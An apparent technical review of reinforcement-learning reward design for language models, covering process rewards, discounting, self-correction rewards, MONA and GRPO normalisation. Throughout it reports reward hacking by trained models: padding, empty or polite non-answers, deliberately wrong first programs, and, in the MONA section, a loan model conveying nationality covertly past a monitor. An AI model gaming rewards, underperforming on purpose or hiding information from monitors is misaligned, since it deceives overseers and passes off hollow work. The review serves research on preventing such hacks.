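Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) noted in *Stop Summation* that when researchers use a process reward model to pick the best of many finished answers, they usually rate each answer by its lowest-scoring step, since one wrong step can ruin a solution. In training, however, they add the step scores up. DeepSeek had listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts, and Cheng and colleagues thought that summing the scores might be the reason.

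The method PURE gives every step up to and including the worst one a return equal to the worst score, and every later step a return of zero. The reasoning is that the earlier steps led the model to the worst one, while the later steps can no longer change the worst score.

To avoid rewriting the training code, they multiply each score by a weight and then let the code sum as usual:

rᵢ* = rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

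The weights add up to 1 and are largest for the lowest scores. Lowering the temperature T puts more of the weight on the worst step. As T approaches zero, that step's weight approaches 1 and the weighted sum approaches the lowest score. Cheng and colleagues trained with T = 0.1.

They illustrate the difference with an answer from training, in which the model had to rotate a complex number and got it wrong. The first three steps consider the method, and the other six attempt the solution. Their process reward model scores steps between −1 and 1, and it gave the incorrect steps negative scores. The table shows the return from each step onwards, before the algorithm subtracts a baseline. The scores were calculated from the differences between the published returns, and the last column applies the same formula with the temperature used in training.

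| Step | Score | Sum | Weighted, T = 1 | Weighted, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, thinking | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 | −0.66 |
| 2, thinking | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 | −0.66 |
| 3, thinking | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 | −0.66 |
| 4, solution | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 | −0.66 |
| 5, solution | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 | −0.66 |
| 6, solution | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 | −0.58 |
| 7, solution | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
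| 8, solution | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 | −0.01 |
| 9, solution | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

When the scores are summed, the thinking steps have positive returns and every solution step has a negative one. Training on this answer makes the model more likely to think about the method and less likely to attempt the solution, so it can learn to do only the thinking. Under the weighted rule, every return is negative, as it would be with an outcome reward for a wrong answer.

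Cheng and colleagues use a temperature of T = 1 in their example, and point out that the largest reduction then falls on step 5, the first mistake. At the temperature they used in training, however, steps 1 to 5 all have a return of −0.66, so training penalizes three good thinking steps as much as the first error.

Giving steps after the worst one a return of zero causes a different problem when scores are positive. Suppose an answer's first step scores 0.5, and its second and final step, which the model is choosing, can score 0.8 or 0.3. The model should choose the 0.8, because the minimum is then 0.5 instead of 0.3. But PURE gives the second step a return of 0 if it scores 0.8, because it then comes after the worst step, and 0.3 if it scores 0.3. With T = 0.1 the returns are 0.04 and 0.26, so the update for that step still favours the worse choice.

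The running minimum that Nägele and colleagues describe avoids this error, because it would give 0 for the first option and −0.2 for the second. Subtracting a constant from all scores, so that none is positive, would also restore the right order. Cheng and colleagues' results don't show how often the error matters in practice.

### Training with the sum and with the minimum

Cheng and colleagues trained three Qwen models on about 8,000 maths problems, using eight answers per problem in each batch. Their main comparison used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which averaged 39.5% on five maths benchmarks before training. With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the average had fallen to about 30%. Adding a reward for correct answers on a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse.

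With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps. The table gives average accuracy for the best version of each model saved during training.

| Training reward | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 39.5% | 38.6% | 33.5% |
| Correct answers only | 48.3% | 43.8% | 40.6% |
| Minimum step score only | 49.3% | 45.6% | 40.3% |
| Minimum step score + correct answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3% | 47.6% | 43.3% |

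Training on the minimum step score alone, without an answer key, matched training on a reward for correct answers. On one benchmark, it reached the same accuracy in about 30% of the training steps.

The 53.3% average depends heavily on AMC23, a benchmark of only 40 problems, where adding a reward for correct answers raised the score from 60.0% to 82.5%. Without AMC23, the averages for Qwen2.5-Math-7B are 45.3% for correct answers only, 45.4% for the minimum and 46.0% for the combination. The other two models scored 2 and 3 points higher with the combination than with the minimum alone. The combination may well help, but by less than the main result suggests.

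The collapse under the sum is too large for the benchmark's small size to explain. However, the sum also produces larger returns, which cause larger updates. In the worked example, its largest return is 2.54, nearly four times the largest under the minimum at T = 0.1. Cheng and colleagues count the minimum's narrower range of returns as one of its advantages. Repeating the run with the summed scores divided by a constant would show how much of the collapse came from the size of the updates and how much from rewarding the wrong steps.

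Lowering the temperature below 0.1 to approximate the minimum more closely did not improve the score. With correct answers for a tenth of the problems, Qwen2.5-7B scored 45.6% at a temperature of 0.1 and 42.8% at both 0.01 and 1. These look like single runs, and the five scores listed for 0.1 are identical to those of a different method in the main results, so one of the two sets may be a copying error.

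Cheng and colleagues both proposed using the minimum and ran this comparison. Gao and colleagues also found evidence that raw sums fail, using different models and a different process reward model, but they did not test the minimum.

### Three kinds of hacking

Cheng and colleagues describe three ways their models exploited the process reward. The first is thinking without solving, as expected from the worked example when step scores are summed. Asked to compute an expression with three trigonometric terms, a model wrote seven titled steps about which identities to use but never put in the numbers.

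The second is to write the whole answer as a single step. The baseline caused this, even though the return was based on the minimum. Cheng and colleagues had tried subtracting the average step reward of the other answers to the same problem, once for every step. If three answers each have a total reward of 0.6 and the average step reward is 0.1, an answer with one step gets 0.5, one with six steps gets 0, and one with twelve steps gets −0.6. The model learned to avoid the blank lines that separate steps, so the process reward model had only one long block to score. A different baseline, which spreads the other answers' returns over the maximum answer length in tokens, removed the penalty for extra steps.

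The third is to write nothing useful. At step 270 of the run with the minimum alone, the process reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had begun to reply with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or an empty answer. Every run that relied only on the process reward model ended this way.

Cheng and colleagues blame the design of the process reward model, which processes text from left to right, so a step's score can't depend on whether anything follows it. But using the minimum step score also contributes because it rewards stopping early, and a response containing only a high-scoring polite phrase has a high minimum. Supplying correct answers for 800 of the 8,000 problems prevented such responses, presumably because "Thank you." gets no reward when a program checks the result.

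Another weakness was that the check on answers passed long, highly repetitive ones if their final results were right. In another run, Cheng and colleagues doubled the process reward. Such answers began to pass the check at step 361, and training collapsed at step 365. The researchers tried giving zero to answers that a program flagged as repetitive, but the model switched to repeating itself in different words, which the program could not detect.

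### Reducing the process reward during training

A developer can also use the process reward only early in training. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, tried this with Qwen3.5-9B, which they trained to edit film trailers. The model had to choose shots, order them, trim them, or finish the sound and transitions. It did this over many turns, using tools to look at footage and produce the edit.

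After each attempt, the model received an outcome score for the finished work. A separate language model also judged each turn. It gave +1 for useful new information or real progress, 0 for routine operations and −1 for errors. The advantage for turn t was

Aₜ = A(outcome) + λ × Aₜ(process)

The process part compares the turn's score with the scores for the same turn number in other attempts at the same task. In one run, the weight λ stayed at 0.5 throughout. As with Delta, each turn received only its own process score, with no scores added from later turns.

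The model still hacked the process reward, which kept rising after update 30 of 50 while the outcome score fell. The trained model made 166 tool calls per attempt, compared with 52 for a model trained on the outcome alone. In 44.1% of its attempts, it ran out of turns or another budget, often while still gathering evidence. This may have happened because looking at more footage could earn +1, while saving the finished edit might count as routine and earn 0. The turn that submitted the work would then score lower than turns in attempts that were still exploring.

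In another run, Zhao and colleagues kept λ at 0.5 until update 20 and then reduced it to zero by update 30, using the formula 0.5 × (1 − (u − 20)/10)³ for update u. By update 25, λ had fallen to 0.0625. The last twenty updates used only the outcome reward, so habits that raised the judge's score without improving the edit no longer increased the reward.

| Training reward | Average of three shorter task types | Sound and transitions | All tasks | Attempts cut short |
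|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.388 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 0.559 | 0.201 | 0.413 | 0.3% |
| Outcome + process, fixed weight | about 0.41 | 0.239 | 0.334 | 44.1% |
| Outcome + process, decaying weight | 0.568 | 0.293 | 0.447 | 6.2% |

On the three shorter task types, decaying the process reward's weight gave almost the same result as using no process reward (0.568 against 0.559). The benefit came from the sound and transitions task, which took more than 60 turns on average. By the judge's ratings, the untrained model's attempts at this task mixed good and bad turns much more than its attempts at the others. An outcome reward gives every turn in an attempt the same credit, so it is least informative when an attempt mixes good and bad turns.

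Zhao and colleagues trained each version with only one random seed. They also chose when to reduce λ after seeing when the fixed-weight run went wrong, so a developer with a new task would have to find the right moment again. Reducing λ did not fully fix the problem, since the model still ran out of budget in 6.2% of attempts.

### Faulty scores or a faulty formula

Summing step scores would reward padding even if a process reward model judged the correctness of every step perfectly. A true but useless step would still earn the full score, and a hundred of them would earn a hundred times as much. Taking the minimum of the same scores would instead give the maximum reward to a single true statement with no solution after it.

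An experiment can separate the two faults only if the task's true score is fully known. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built such a task from access policies, the rules that allow or block a request. Each request has ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's role. The model must explain a decision by citing the features that caused it. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can check them all and work out exactly which features matter.

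The true reward is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), minus penalties for overlong answers and for stating the wrong decision. Precision (P) is the share of cited features that matter, and recall (R) is the share of a sufficient set of reasons that the model cites. If three features matter, an explanation that cites exactly those three scores 1. An explanation that cites eight features, including those three, has a precision of 0.375 and a recall of 1, so it scores 0.55. A reward based on recall alone gives both explanations a score of 1.

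Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with several versions of the reward, then measured the true score. Some versions used perfect judgements of the features but left precision out of the formula. Others had the right formula, but whether each feature counted as cited was randomly flipped.

| Judgements of features | Formula | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Precision and recall | 0.871 |
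| Exact | Recall only | 0.692 |
| 5% flipped | Precision and recall | 0.821 |
| 15% flipped | Precision and recall | 0.678 |
| 30% flipped | Precision and recall | 0.641 |

The model started at 0.731, and the first row is the mean of two runs. The bad formula did about as much harm as flipping 15% of the judgements, but the models behaved differently. With recall alone, the model padded its explanations, and the average number of features it cited rose from 6.1 to 7.4. Its training reward was nearly perfect, at 0.974 on new requests, while its true score fell. With noisy judgements, the model did not pad, and its training reward was lower than its true score. A developer watching only the training reward would have noticed a problem with noisy judgements but not with recall alone.

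This is an analogy for step scores rather than a direct test, because the model received one reward for the whole explanation, not a sum of scores over steps. Recall also cannot rise above 1, whereas a sum of step scores has no limit. In both settings, the reward did not penalize extra items, and the model responded by adding more.

The effect had the same direction in replications but was smaller. In a second software implementation, dropping precision reduced performance by 0.122 relative to training on the exact reward, compared with about 0.18 in the first. For another reward that ignored padding, the reduction was 0.218 in the first implementation and between 0.017 and 0.096 across ten later runs. Arunkumar and colleagues tested several explanations for the difference, including arithmetic precision and the number of trainable parameters, but none accounted for it.

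They also checked each reward before training, using explanations with known true scores. Counting ties as half, the recall-only reward ranked the worse of two explanations higher 13.2% of the time, and the reward with 15% of judgements flipped did so 14.3% of the time. The two rewards also did nearly equal harm, but their errors differed in direction, with the recall-only reward giving scores that were too high on average. A process reward model that grades single steps well can still give the longer answer a higher total, so a similar check for step scores would have to compare whole answers under the complete formula, as Gao and colleagues did with their padded solutions.

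## Language-model experiments on discounting and on weighting turns

Discounting favours short answers even when a model gets only one reward, at the end. With γ = 0.999, the discounted reward for a correct answer is 37% of its full value after 1,000 tokens and 5% after 3,000. The model can therefore raise its return by reasoning more briefly, even if its answers don't improve.

### Discounting to shorten reasoning

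Some developers want this effect, because long reasoning is slow and expensive. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, trained four models on maths problems with GRPO, the common group method. Their reward for an answer was

R = γᴷ × (reward for correctness) + (reward for format)

K is the number of tokens in the reasoning, which the model writes between special tags, and excludes tokens in the final answer. When the researchers discounted the whole response instead, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, fell by 0.5 to 1 point. The model sometimes left out formatting that the verifier needed, or saved tokens by dropping zeros from long numbers.

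In theory, a γ close enough to 1 only breaks ties. If p is the probability of a correct answer and L is the average length of the correct ones, the discounted value is approximately

p × (1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1))

As γ approaches 1, the second factor also approaches 1, so accuracy determines the ranking. Among equally accurate policies, the one with the shortest correct answers ranks highest.

How close γ must be to 1 for the more accurate policy to be preferred depends on the policies being compared. Suppose one policy is right 80% of the time and takes 1,000 tokens, while another is right 75% of the time and takes 500. With γ = 0.9999, their discounted values are 0.724 and 0.713, so the more accurate policy is preferred. With γ = 0.999, the values are 0.294 and 0.455, so the shorter one is preferred. The two values are equal at a γ of about 0.99987. If the shorter policy were right 79% of the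 time, they would be equal at about 0.99997.

Ayoub and colleagues prove that a safe γ below 1 exists for any finite set of policies, and they derive a bound on it. The bound moves closer to 1 as the number of possible situations grows. For a language model, that number is the number of possible texts, so the bound gives no practical guidance. They instead searched for the γ that shortened answers the most without lowering accuracy on the training problems.

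| Model | Test | Accuracy, undiscounted | Accuracy, discounted | Tokens, undiscounted | Tokens, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.06% | 91.07% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.87% | 81.07% | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.80% | 64.55% | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.48% | 24.75% | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.00% | 61.00% | 1,134 | 716 |
| Phi-4 | Olympiad | 36.91% | 35.67% | 1,060 | 708 |
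| Qwen2.5 14B | AMC 2023 | 50.00% | 59.50% | 737 | 582 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Olympiad | 35.13% | 34.76% | 798 | 684 |

Answers became 13% to 37% shorter in these comparisons, and accuracy hardly changed on the larger tests. The gains of about 10 points on AMC 2023 amount to four problems out of 40. Both models did slightly worse on the Olympiad problems, so these results give little reason to think discounting improved their reasoning.

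The researchers reported only values of γ that had preserved accuracy in training, which favours this result. They also sometimes let the discounted models generate more answers per problem, to make up for the answers being shorter. The experiments suggest that discounting can shorten answers with little loss of accuracy, but this may depend on choosing γ carefully. When the researchers varied γ for a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, lower values kept shortening its answers but could also reduce its accuracy.

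Group normalisation can make the pressure towards short answers much stronger than you would expect from γ. Suppose a model writes two correct answers to a problem, of 500 and 1,000 tokens. With γ = 0.9999, their discounted rewards are 0.951 and 0.905. After subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if one answer had been right and the other wrong. Any other γ below 1 would give the same result. On problems that the model always solves, the usual version of GRPO therefore favours shorter answers as strongly as it favours correct answers on other problems.

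This may be part of why training needs something to slow changes in the policy. Ayoub and colleagues warn that a policy that changes too quickly can learn to stop early and forget how to reason, so they penalise it for moving away from a recent copy of itself.

They also treat discounting as equivalent to a small penalty for each token. The two are nearly the same for correct answers, but not for wrong ones. A wrong answer scores zero under discounting, whatever its length, while a per-token penalty lowers its score as it gets longer. With the penalty, the model therefore gets more reward by giving up quickly on problems it is likely to get wrong.

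### A separate discount factor for each reward

In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) had the opposite aim of getting models to reason for longer without making training unstable. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on long solutions written by another model, then trained them with PPO on 7,500 competition problems. When a correct answer simply earned a reward of 1, the reasoning grew to the limit of about 16,000 tokens. Many answers were then cut off, and accuracy fell.

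The researchers replaced this reward with one that depended on length. A short correct answer earned more than a long one. For wrong answers, the penalty was smaller when the answer was long, to encourage the model to keep thinking when it was unlikely to be right. This made training more stable and improved results on other tests.

With enough training, the model began to lengthen its answers to hard questions by repeating itself. The reward encouraged this because longer wrong answers received a smaller penalty. Yeo and colleagues added a penalty for repeated phrases, which worked best when they applied it to the repeated tokens instead of the whole answer.

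They also gave each reward its own γ. A low γ keeps the repetition penalty close to the tokens that caused it, whereas the correctness reward needs a high γ to reach the beginning of the reasoning. When the correctness reward's γ was too low, the model abandoned approaches early. With γ = 0.99, for example, a token written 500 tokens before the end receives only 0.7% of the final reward, so the opening steps of a slow but sound method get almost no reward.

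The two experiments used γ differently, which helps explain why their results differed. Ayoub and colleagues discounted the reward once for the whole answer and gave every token the same credit. With γ = 0.999, each token in a correct answer with 1,000 reasoning tokens receives 0.37. If an algorithm instead discounts from each token to the end, the first token still receives 0.37, but the last receives 1. Both methods make long answers less attractive, but the second also makes early tokens count for less than late ones.

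### Discounting over turns

When a model acts over several turns, developers can discount once per turn instead of once per token. Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *GEM*, tested this with a game in which the model guesses a number between 1 and 50 and is told after each guess whether the number is higher or lower. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with a simple policy-gradient method that scales each turn's return relative to the returns in the whole batch.

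Lower values of γ led to fewer turns. With γ = 0.9, the model learned binary search, which halves the remaining range with each guess. In a sample game, it guessed 25, 12, 18, 21, 23 and then the correct number, 22. With γ = 0.999, the model failed the sample game after ten guesses, at least one of them a repeat. Liu and colleagues give the optimal number of turns as log₂(50), or about 5.6. By exact count, binary search takes at most six guesses and an average of 4.9.

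The paper attributes the failure to a lack of incentive to finish early. With γ = 0.9, a correct sixth guess is worth 0.59 and a correct tenth guess 0.39, while with γ = 0.999 they are worth 0.995 and 0.991. But a weak incentive to finish early doesn't explain why the model ran out of guesses, since it then misses the reward for a correct guess with either γ. The lower γ may also have made learning easier by giving more credit to the guesses just before a success.

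Speed is a sensible goal in this game, because a good player never needs more than six turns. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that discounting did harm on tasks that may need dozens of turns. The tasks came from AppWorld, a simulation in which a model carries out requests across several apps and a program tests the final state.

Their method, ProCredit, runs the same tests after every turn. It defines progress as the fraction of tests that pass, and gives each turn 0.5 times the change in progress. Completing the task earns another 1 at the end. Suppose the user wants one alarm moved and two others switched off, with a test for each change. An attempt that makes only two of these changes fails the task but still earns 0.33, while one that only reads the list of alarms earns nothing.

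With γ = 1, each turn's credit is the sum of the rewards from that turn onwards. A turn that makes one of the changes therefore gets 0.17 more credit than the next turn, and a turn that only looks something up gets the same credit as the next. As with potential-based shaping, making a change and then undoing it earns no net reward.

The table gives the percentage of tasks that three sizes of Qwen3.5 completed, averaged over three training runs. The tasks come from the test set whose apps all appeared in training.

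| How training assigns credit | 4B | 9B | 35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final outcome only (GRPO) | 66.3% | 72.8% | 75.0% |
| Final outcome plus final progress, shared by all turns | 65.4% | 74.8% | 76.4% |
| ProCredit, γ = 1 | 71.5% | 78.2% | 78.7% |
| ProCredit, γ = 0.95 | 68.5% | 68.2% | 65.1% |

Adding progress to the total score did not help consistently. Most of the improvement came from crediting progress to the turn that made it, but discounting more than cancelled that improvement for the two larger models. The pattern was similar for another method, GiGPO, where removing discounting (raising γ from 0.95 to 1) increased completion from 57.0% to 74.4% for the largest model but made almost no difference for the smallest.

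Ma and colleagues call the cause a "length tax". With γ = 0.95, the first turn of a successful ten-turn attempt receives 0.63 of the final reward, and the first turn of a successful twenty-turn attempt receives 0.38. On this part of the credit, a ten-turn route that works 65% of the time is worth 0.41 on average, more than the 0.38 for a twenty-turn route that always works. With discounting, attempts were 9% shorter than GRPO's for the 4B model and 20% shorter for the 9B model. Without discounting, they were about as long as GRPO's. The losses with discounting were concentrated on medium and hard tasks.

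Lowering γ below 1 also means that the progress rewards, which are plain differences in progress, no longer cancel when a model makes a change and then undoes it. With γ = 0.95, making one of three changes and undoing it on the next turn gives a small net reward of about 0.008. The discounted models probably weren't exploiting this, since their attempts became shorter, but the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the length tax.

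The experiment tested only γ = 0.95, which is low for attempts of this length. A reward 20 turns away keeps 36% of its value at γ = 0.95, but 98% at γ = 0.999. A γ that close to 1 might save some turns without lowering success on the hard tasks, as the tuned values did for maths answers.

### Rewarding a correction

A developer who wants a model to correct its own mistakes has to decide how much the first attempt should count. Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, trained models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to write a program and then revise it. The model didn't learn whether its first program had worked. With r₁ and r₂ as the fractions of tests that the two programs passed, the reward was

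R = (r₂ − r₁) + γr₁

This is an unusual use of γ, because it multiplies the earlier reward instead of the later one. The formula can also be written as r₂ − (1 − γ)r₁, which shows that a good first program lowers the reward whenever γ is below 1. If each program passes either all of its tests or none, the possible rewards are:

| First program, second program | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
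| Right, right | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Wrong, right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right, wrong | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong, wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At γ = 0, a model that is right twice gets no reward, and one that makes a mistake and fixes it gets a reward of 1. Cho and colleagues found that the model often increased its reward by deliberately making the first program worse. At γ = 1, only the second program counts, so writing its best program first and then repeating it would earn the model as much as a real correction. The two programs became closely tied to each other, and the model did not learn to correct itself.

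Training was unstable at γ = 2, which adds the two scores. The researchers suggest that the algorithm couldn't attribute the reward to the program that had earned it. The larger rewards may also have contributed.

They settled on γ = 0.5. On MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B then solved 45.0% of problems on the first try and 54.2% on the second. The second try corrected a wrong program on 11.0% of all the problems and broke a correct one on 1.8%. A comparison model whose training optimised only the second program went from 46.4% to 48.6%.

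According to the table, though, γ = 0.5 still gives twice as much reward for making a mistake and fixing it as for being right both times. The model may not have been good enough at fixing mistakes to exploit this. After training, a correct first program stayed correct about 96% of the time, and the model fixed an incorrect one about 20% of the time. At those rates, the average reward is 0.96 − 0.5 = 0.46 after a correct first program and 0.20 after an incorrect one. At γ = 0 the averages would be −0.04 and 0.20, so the model would get more reward by deliberately getting the first program wrong.

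The protection from using a γ of 0.5 depends on the model being bad at repairing mistakes. The 20% figure comes from problems the model got wrong by itself, which are likely to be harder. A model that can already solve a problem could insert a mistake and then remove it, earning nearly 1 instead of 0.5. Using a γ of 0.5 with a more capable model could therefore bring back the hack seen at γ = 0.

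### Setting the discount factor to zero

In the usual formula, γ discounts later rewards, so setting it to 0 means that training evaluates each action only by its immediate reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose this as a safety measure in *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"). It targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high return from an undesired strategy that requires at least two steps working together.

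An agent that learned only from immediate rewards would have little reason to do anything useful for later, so MONA adds a second reward:

score for an action = immediate reward + approval

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer may be a person, a trained reward model or another AI system. The overseer can take any amount of time and predict as far ahead as possible, but must not wait to see how the action turns out.

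Suppose a model first writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and gets a reward at the second step for passing its own tests. The overseer checks whether the tests are correct but doesn't notice whether they are too simple. With invented numbers, the credit for the first step is:

| Tests | Reward for tests | Reward for program | Credit for first step, γ = 1 | Credit for first step, γ = 0 |
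|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and varied | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Correct but too simple | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

With γ = 1, training encourages the model to write simple tests because they make the next step easier. Setting γ = 0 removes this incentive, even though the overseer still hasn't noticed the problem. An overseer who valued variety would also encourage the model to write good tests. But if simple tests were also easier to get right, they would earn more reward at the first step, and MONA would encourage them too.

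Farquhar and colleagues state the general result in terms of control incentives. An agent has an incentive to control something if setting it directly could raise the agent's score. They prove that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all the later states and rewards in an episode, while a MONA agent has no such incentive beyond the current step. The MONA agent still has a reason to influence the overseer's approval of its current action, for example by making a bad action look promising.

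This result is about the objective, and a trained network can still behave in ways its objective doesn't reward. The same network usually chooses the actions at every step, so what it learns at one step may affect what it does at another. MONA also leaves in place any tendency to plan ahead that the model already had.

### Tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments built to contain a multi-step hack. Within each environment, both methods received the same rewards, but they differed in whether rewards from later steps affected the training of earlier steps.

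In the first environment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then a solution. The researchers told it to act as a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at these problems to leave room for improvement. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivial to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the programs were better. The researchers ran each method ten times. The model sometimes tried the hack under both methods, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

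In the second environment, the same model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the invented data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time, so the model could gain by passing nationality on in a hidden form.

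The model given ordinary training scored higher than should have been possible without knowing the applicant's nationality, and the monitor found almost nothing. This model had learned to describe identical finances more favourably for some nationalities than for others. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, its decisions became much less accurate. The MONA model scored about as well as a model can without knowing the nationality, and the same change had no effect on it.

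Hidden communication can develop without a penalty for open communication, as long as a later reward makes it useful. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that the model gained by mentioning nationality, and the results were much the same. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training.

The third environment was a small grid with no language model. The agent was meant to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. An agent that blocked the camera could push in a second box and get the reward twice. A fully myopic agent did not learn to block the camera, but agents trained to consider more steps did.

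The researchers also varied how far ahead the agent looked and how much random error the approval contained. With more error, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with a lot of error, the agent performed well without the hack at some horizons. However, the approval was based on the values of a policy that already behaved as intended, so the designer had to know what good behaviour looked like. In a real task, an overseer would have to work this out.

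The two language-model environments have only two steps each and use one model. Their results show that the mechanism can work, but not how well approval would guide an agent through hundreds of turns.

### When approval depends on results

An overseer might try to improve its approval by checking what happens after an action. In the loan environment, Farquhar and colleagues gave the rewritten application to a frozen copy of the model and used the quality of the copy's decision as the approval. The hack returned, with the model learning to convey nationality through the tone of its summary and the frozen copy responding to it.

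They rank ways of giving approval by how much they depend on results. In the safest, the overseer predicts how he or she would finish the task and judges whether the action would help. This is restrictive, because an overseer may recognise a good plan without being able to carry it out, so they expect that estimating how useful the action would be if the agent continued will often be better. At the other extreme, the overseer lets the agent finish and uses the final reward as the approval, which is the same as ordinary training.

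Better forecasting can also lead an overseer to encourage a hack without knowing it. If the overseer of the loan task relied on a prediction market, traders might spot the hidden signal, correctly expect the agent to score well, and bid up the approval it receives.

### Costs and objections

The main drawback of MONA is that the agent won't learn good strategies that the overseer can't recognise. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, that experts first thought was a mistake and later judged brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA. They think an agent trained with MONA could still exceed human performance, because judging a plan is often easier than producing one. But they expect it to get less measured reward than an ordinarily trained agent, almost by definition, and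 they did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025.

As a compromise, training can count only the rewards from the next few steps. The agent can then plan further ahead, but it can also learn any hack that fits within those steps. Because the window moves forward with the agent, the agent's plans can also become inconsistent, as happens with the agent that never collects its reward.

MONA does not prevent hacks that need only one step. In the programming environment, the model could look at the tests and write a program that hard-coded the expected outputs. A chatbot can win approval with a single flattering answer. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such hacks are usually easier to detect, and that developers should make each step small enough to evaluate accurately. They recommend combining MONA with methods that help overseers judge individual steps.

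The film-trailer experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests that this may be hard, since the model hacked its process scores even though each score affected only its own turn. The experiment shows that a judge who evaluates one turn at a time can still approve too much, but it did not test MONA, because every turn was also rewarded for the outcome.

In a 2020 essay, Richard Ngo questioned the value of myopic training because a model may learn to pursue long-term aims anyway. Farquhar and colleagues cite the essay and accept that MONA can't rule this out. For instance, a model that acquired a lasting goal in earlier training might follow a multi-step plan that its current rewards don't encourage.

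For current systems, Farquhar and colleagues recommend first trying the simpler alternative of watching for hacks and penalising them. They worry that a capable agent may learn to hide its hacks instead of stopping them. They compare this to using a weak antibiotic, which kills the vulnerable bacteria and leaves the resistant ones. On this view, MONA is most useful where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and the developer doesn't trust the monitor to catch them.

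## Language-model experiments on rescaling whole answers

The discount factor sets weights within an episode. When a language model gets one reward per answer and every token shares it, the designer still has to decide how strongly each whole answer should change the model. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the common group method, does this with two divisions. It samples G answers to a prompt and gives answer i, which has reward Rᵢ, the advantage

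Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ)/σ

Here μ is the mean of the group's rewards and σ is their standard deviation. The update for the prompt is proportional to

(1/G) Σᵢ (1/Lᵢ) Σₜ Aᵢ ∇ log π(token t of answer i)

where Lᵢ is the number of tokens in answer i. The full method also limits how far one batch can move the policy. Subtracting μ only rescales the average update, but dividing by σ changes the weight of a prompt, and dividing by Lᵢ changes the weight of an answer within it.

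### Dividing by the standard deviation

If a verifier accepts k of the G answers, σ equals √(k(G − k))/G. The table gives the advantages in a group of eight.

| Answers accepted | Accepted answer, not divided | Rejected answer, not divided | Accepted answer, divided by σ | Rejected answer, divided by σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 | −0.125 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
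| 4 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.125 | −0.875 | 0.38 | −2.65 |

Without the division, a lone accepted answer has 1.75 times the advantage of an accepted answer in an evenly split group, and the division raises this ratio to 2.65. The ratios are the same for a lone rejected answer, but its advantage is negative.

A large advantage for one answer doesn't make the prompt's whole update large, because the other seven advantages are small. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that, leaving answer lengths aside, the update for a mixed group is

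σ × (average gradient of accepted answers − average gradient of rejected answers)

The gradients are of each answer's log-probability. If GRPO did not divide by σ, the factor in front would be σ² instead of σ. When one answer in eight is accepted, σ is 0.33 and σ² is 0.11. When four in eight are accepted, σ is 0.5 and σ² is 0.25. If the bracket is equally large in both groups, the group with one accepted answer moves the model 66% as much as the group with four when GRPO divides by σ, and 44% as much when it does not.

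The division also changes what training maximises. Let p be the model's success rate on a prompt. Without the division, the average update follows ∇p, the direction that raises p fastest. In a very large group σ is close to √(p(1 − p)), so dividing by it turns the average update into

∇p / √(p(1 − p))

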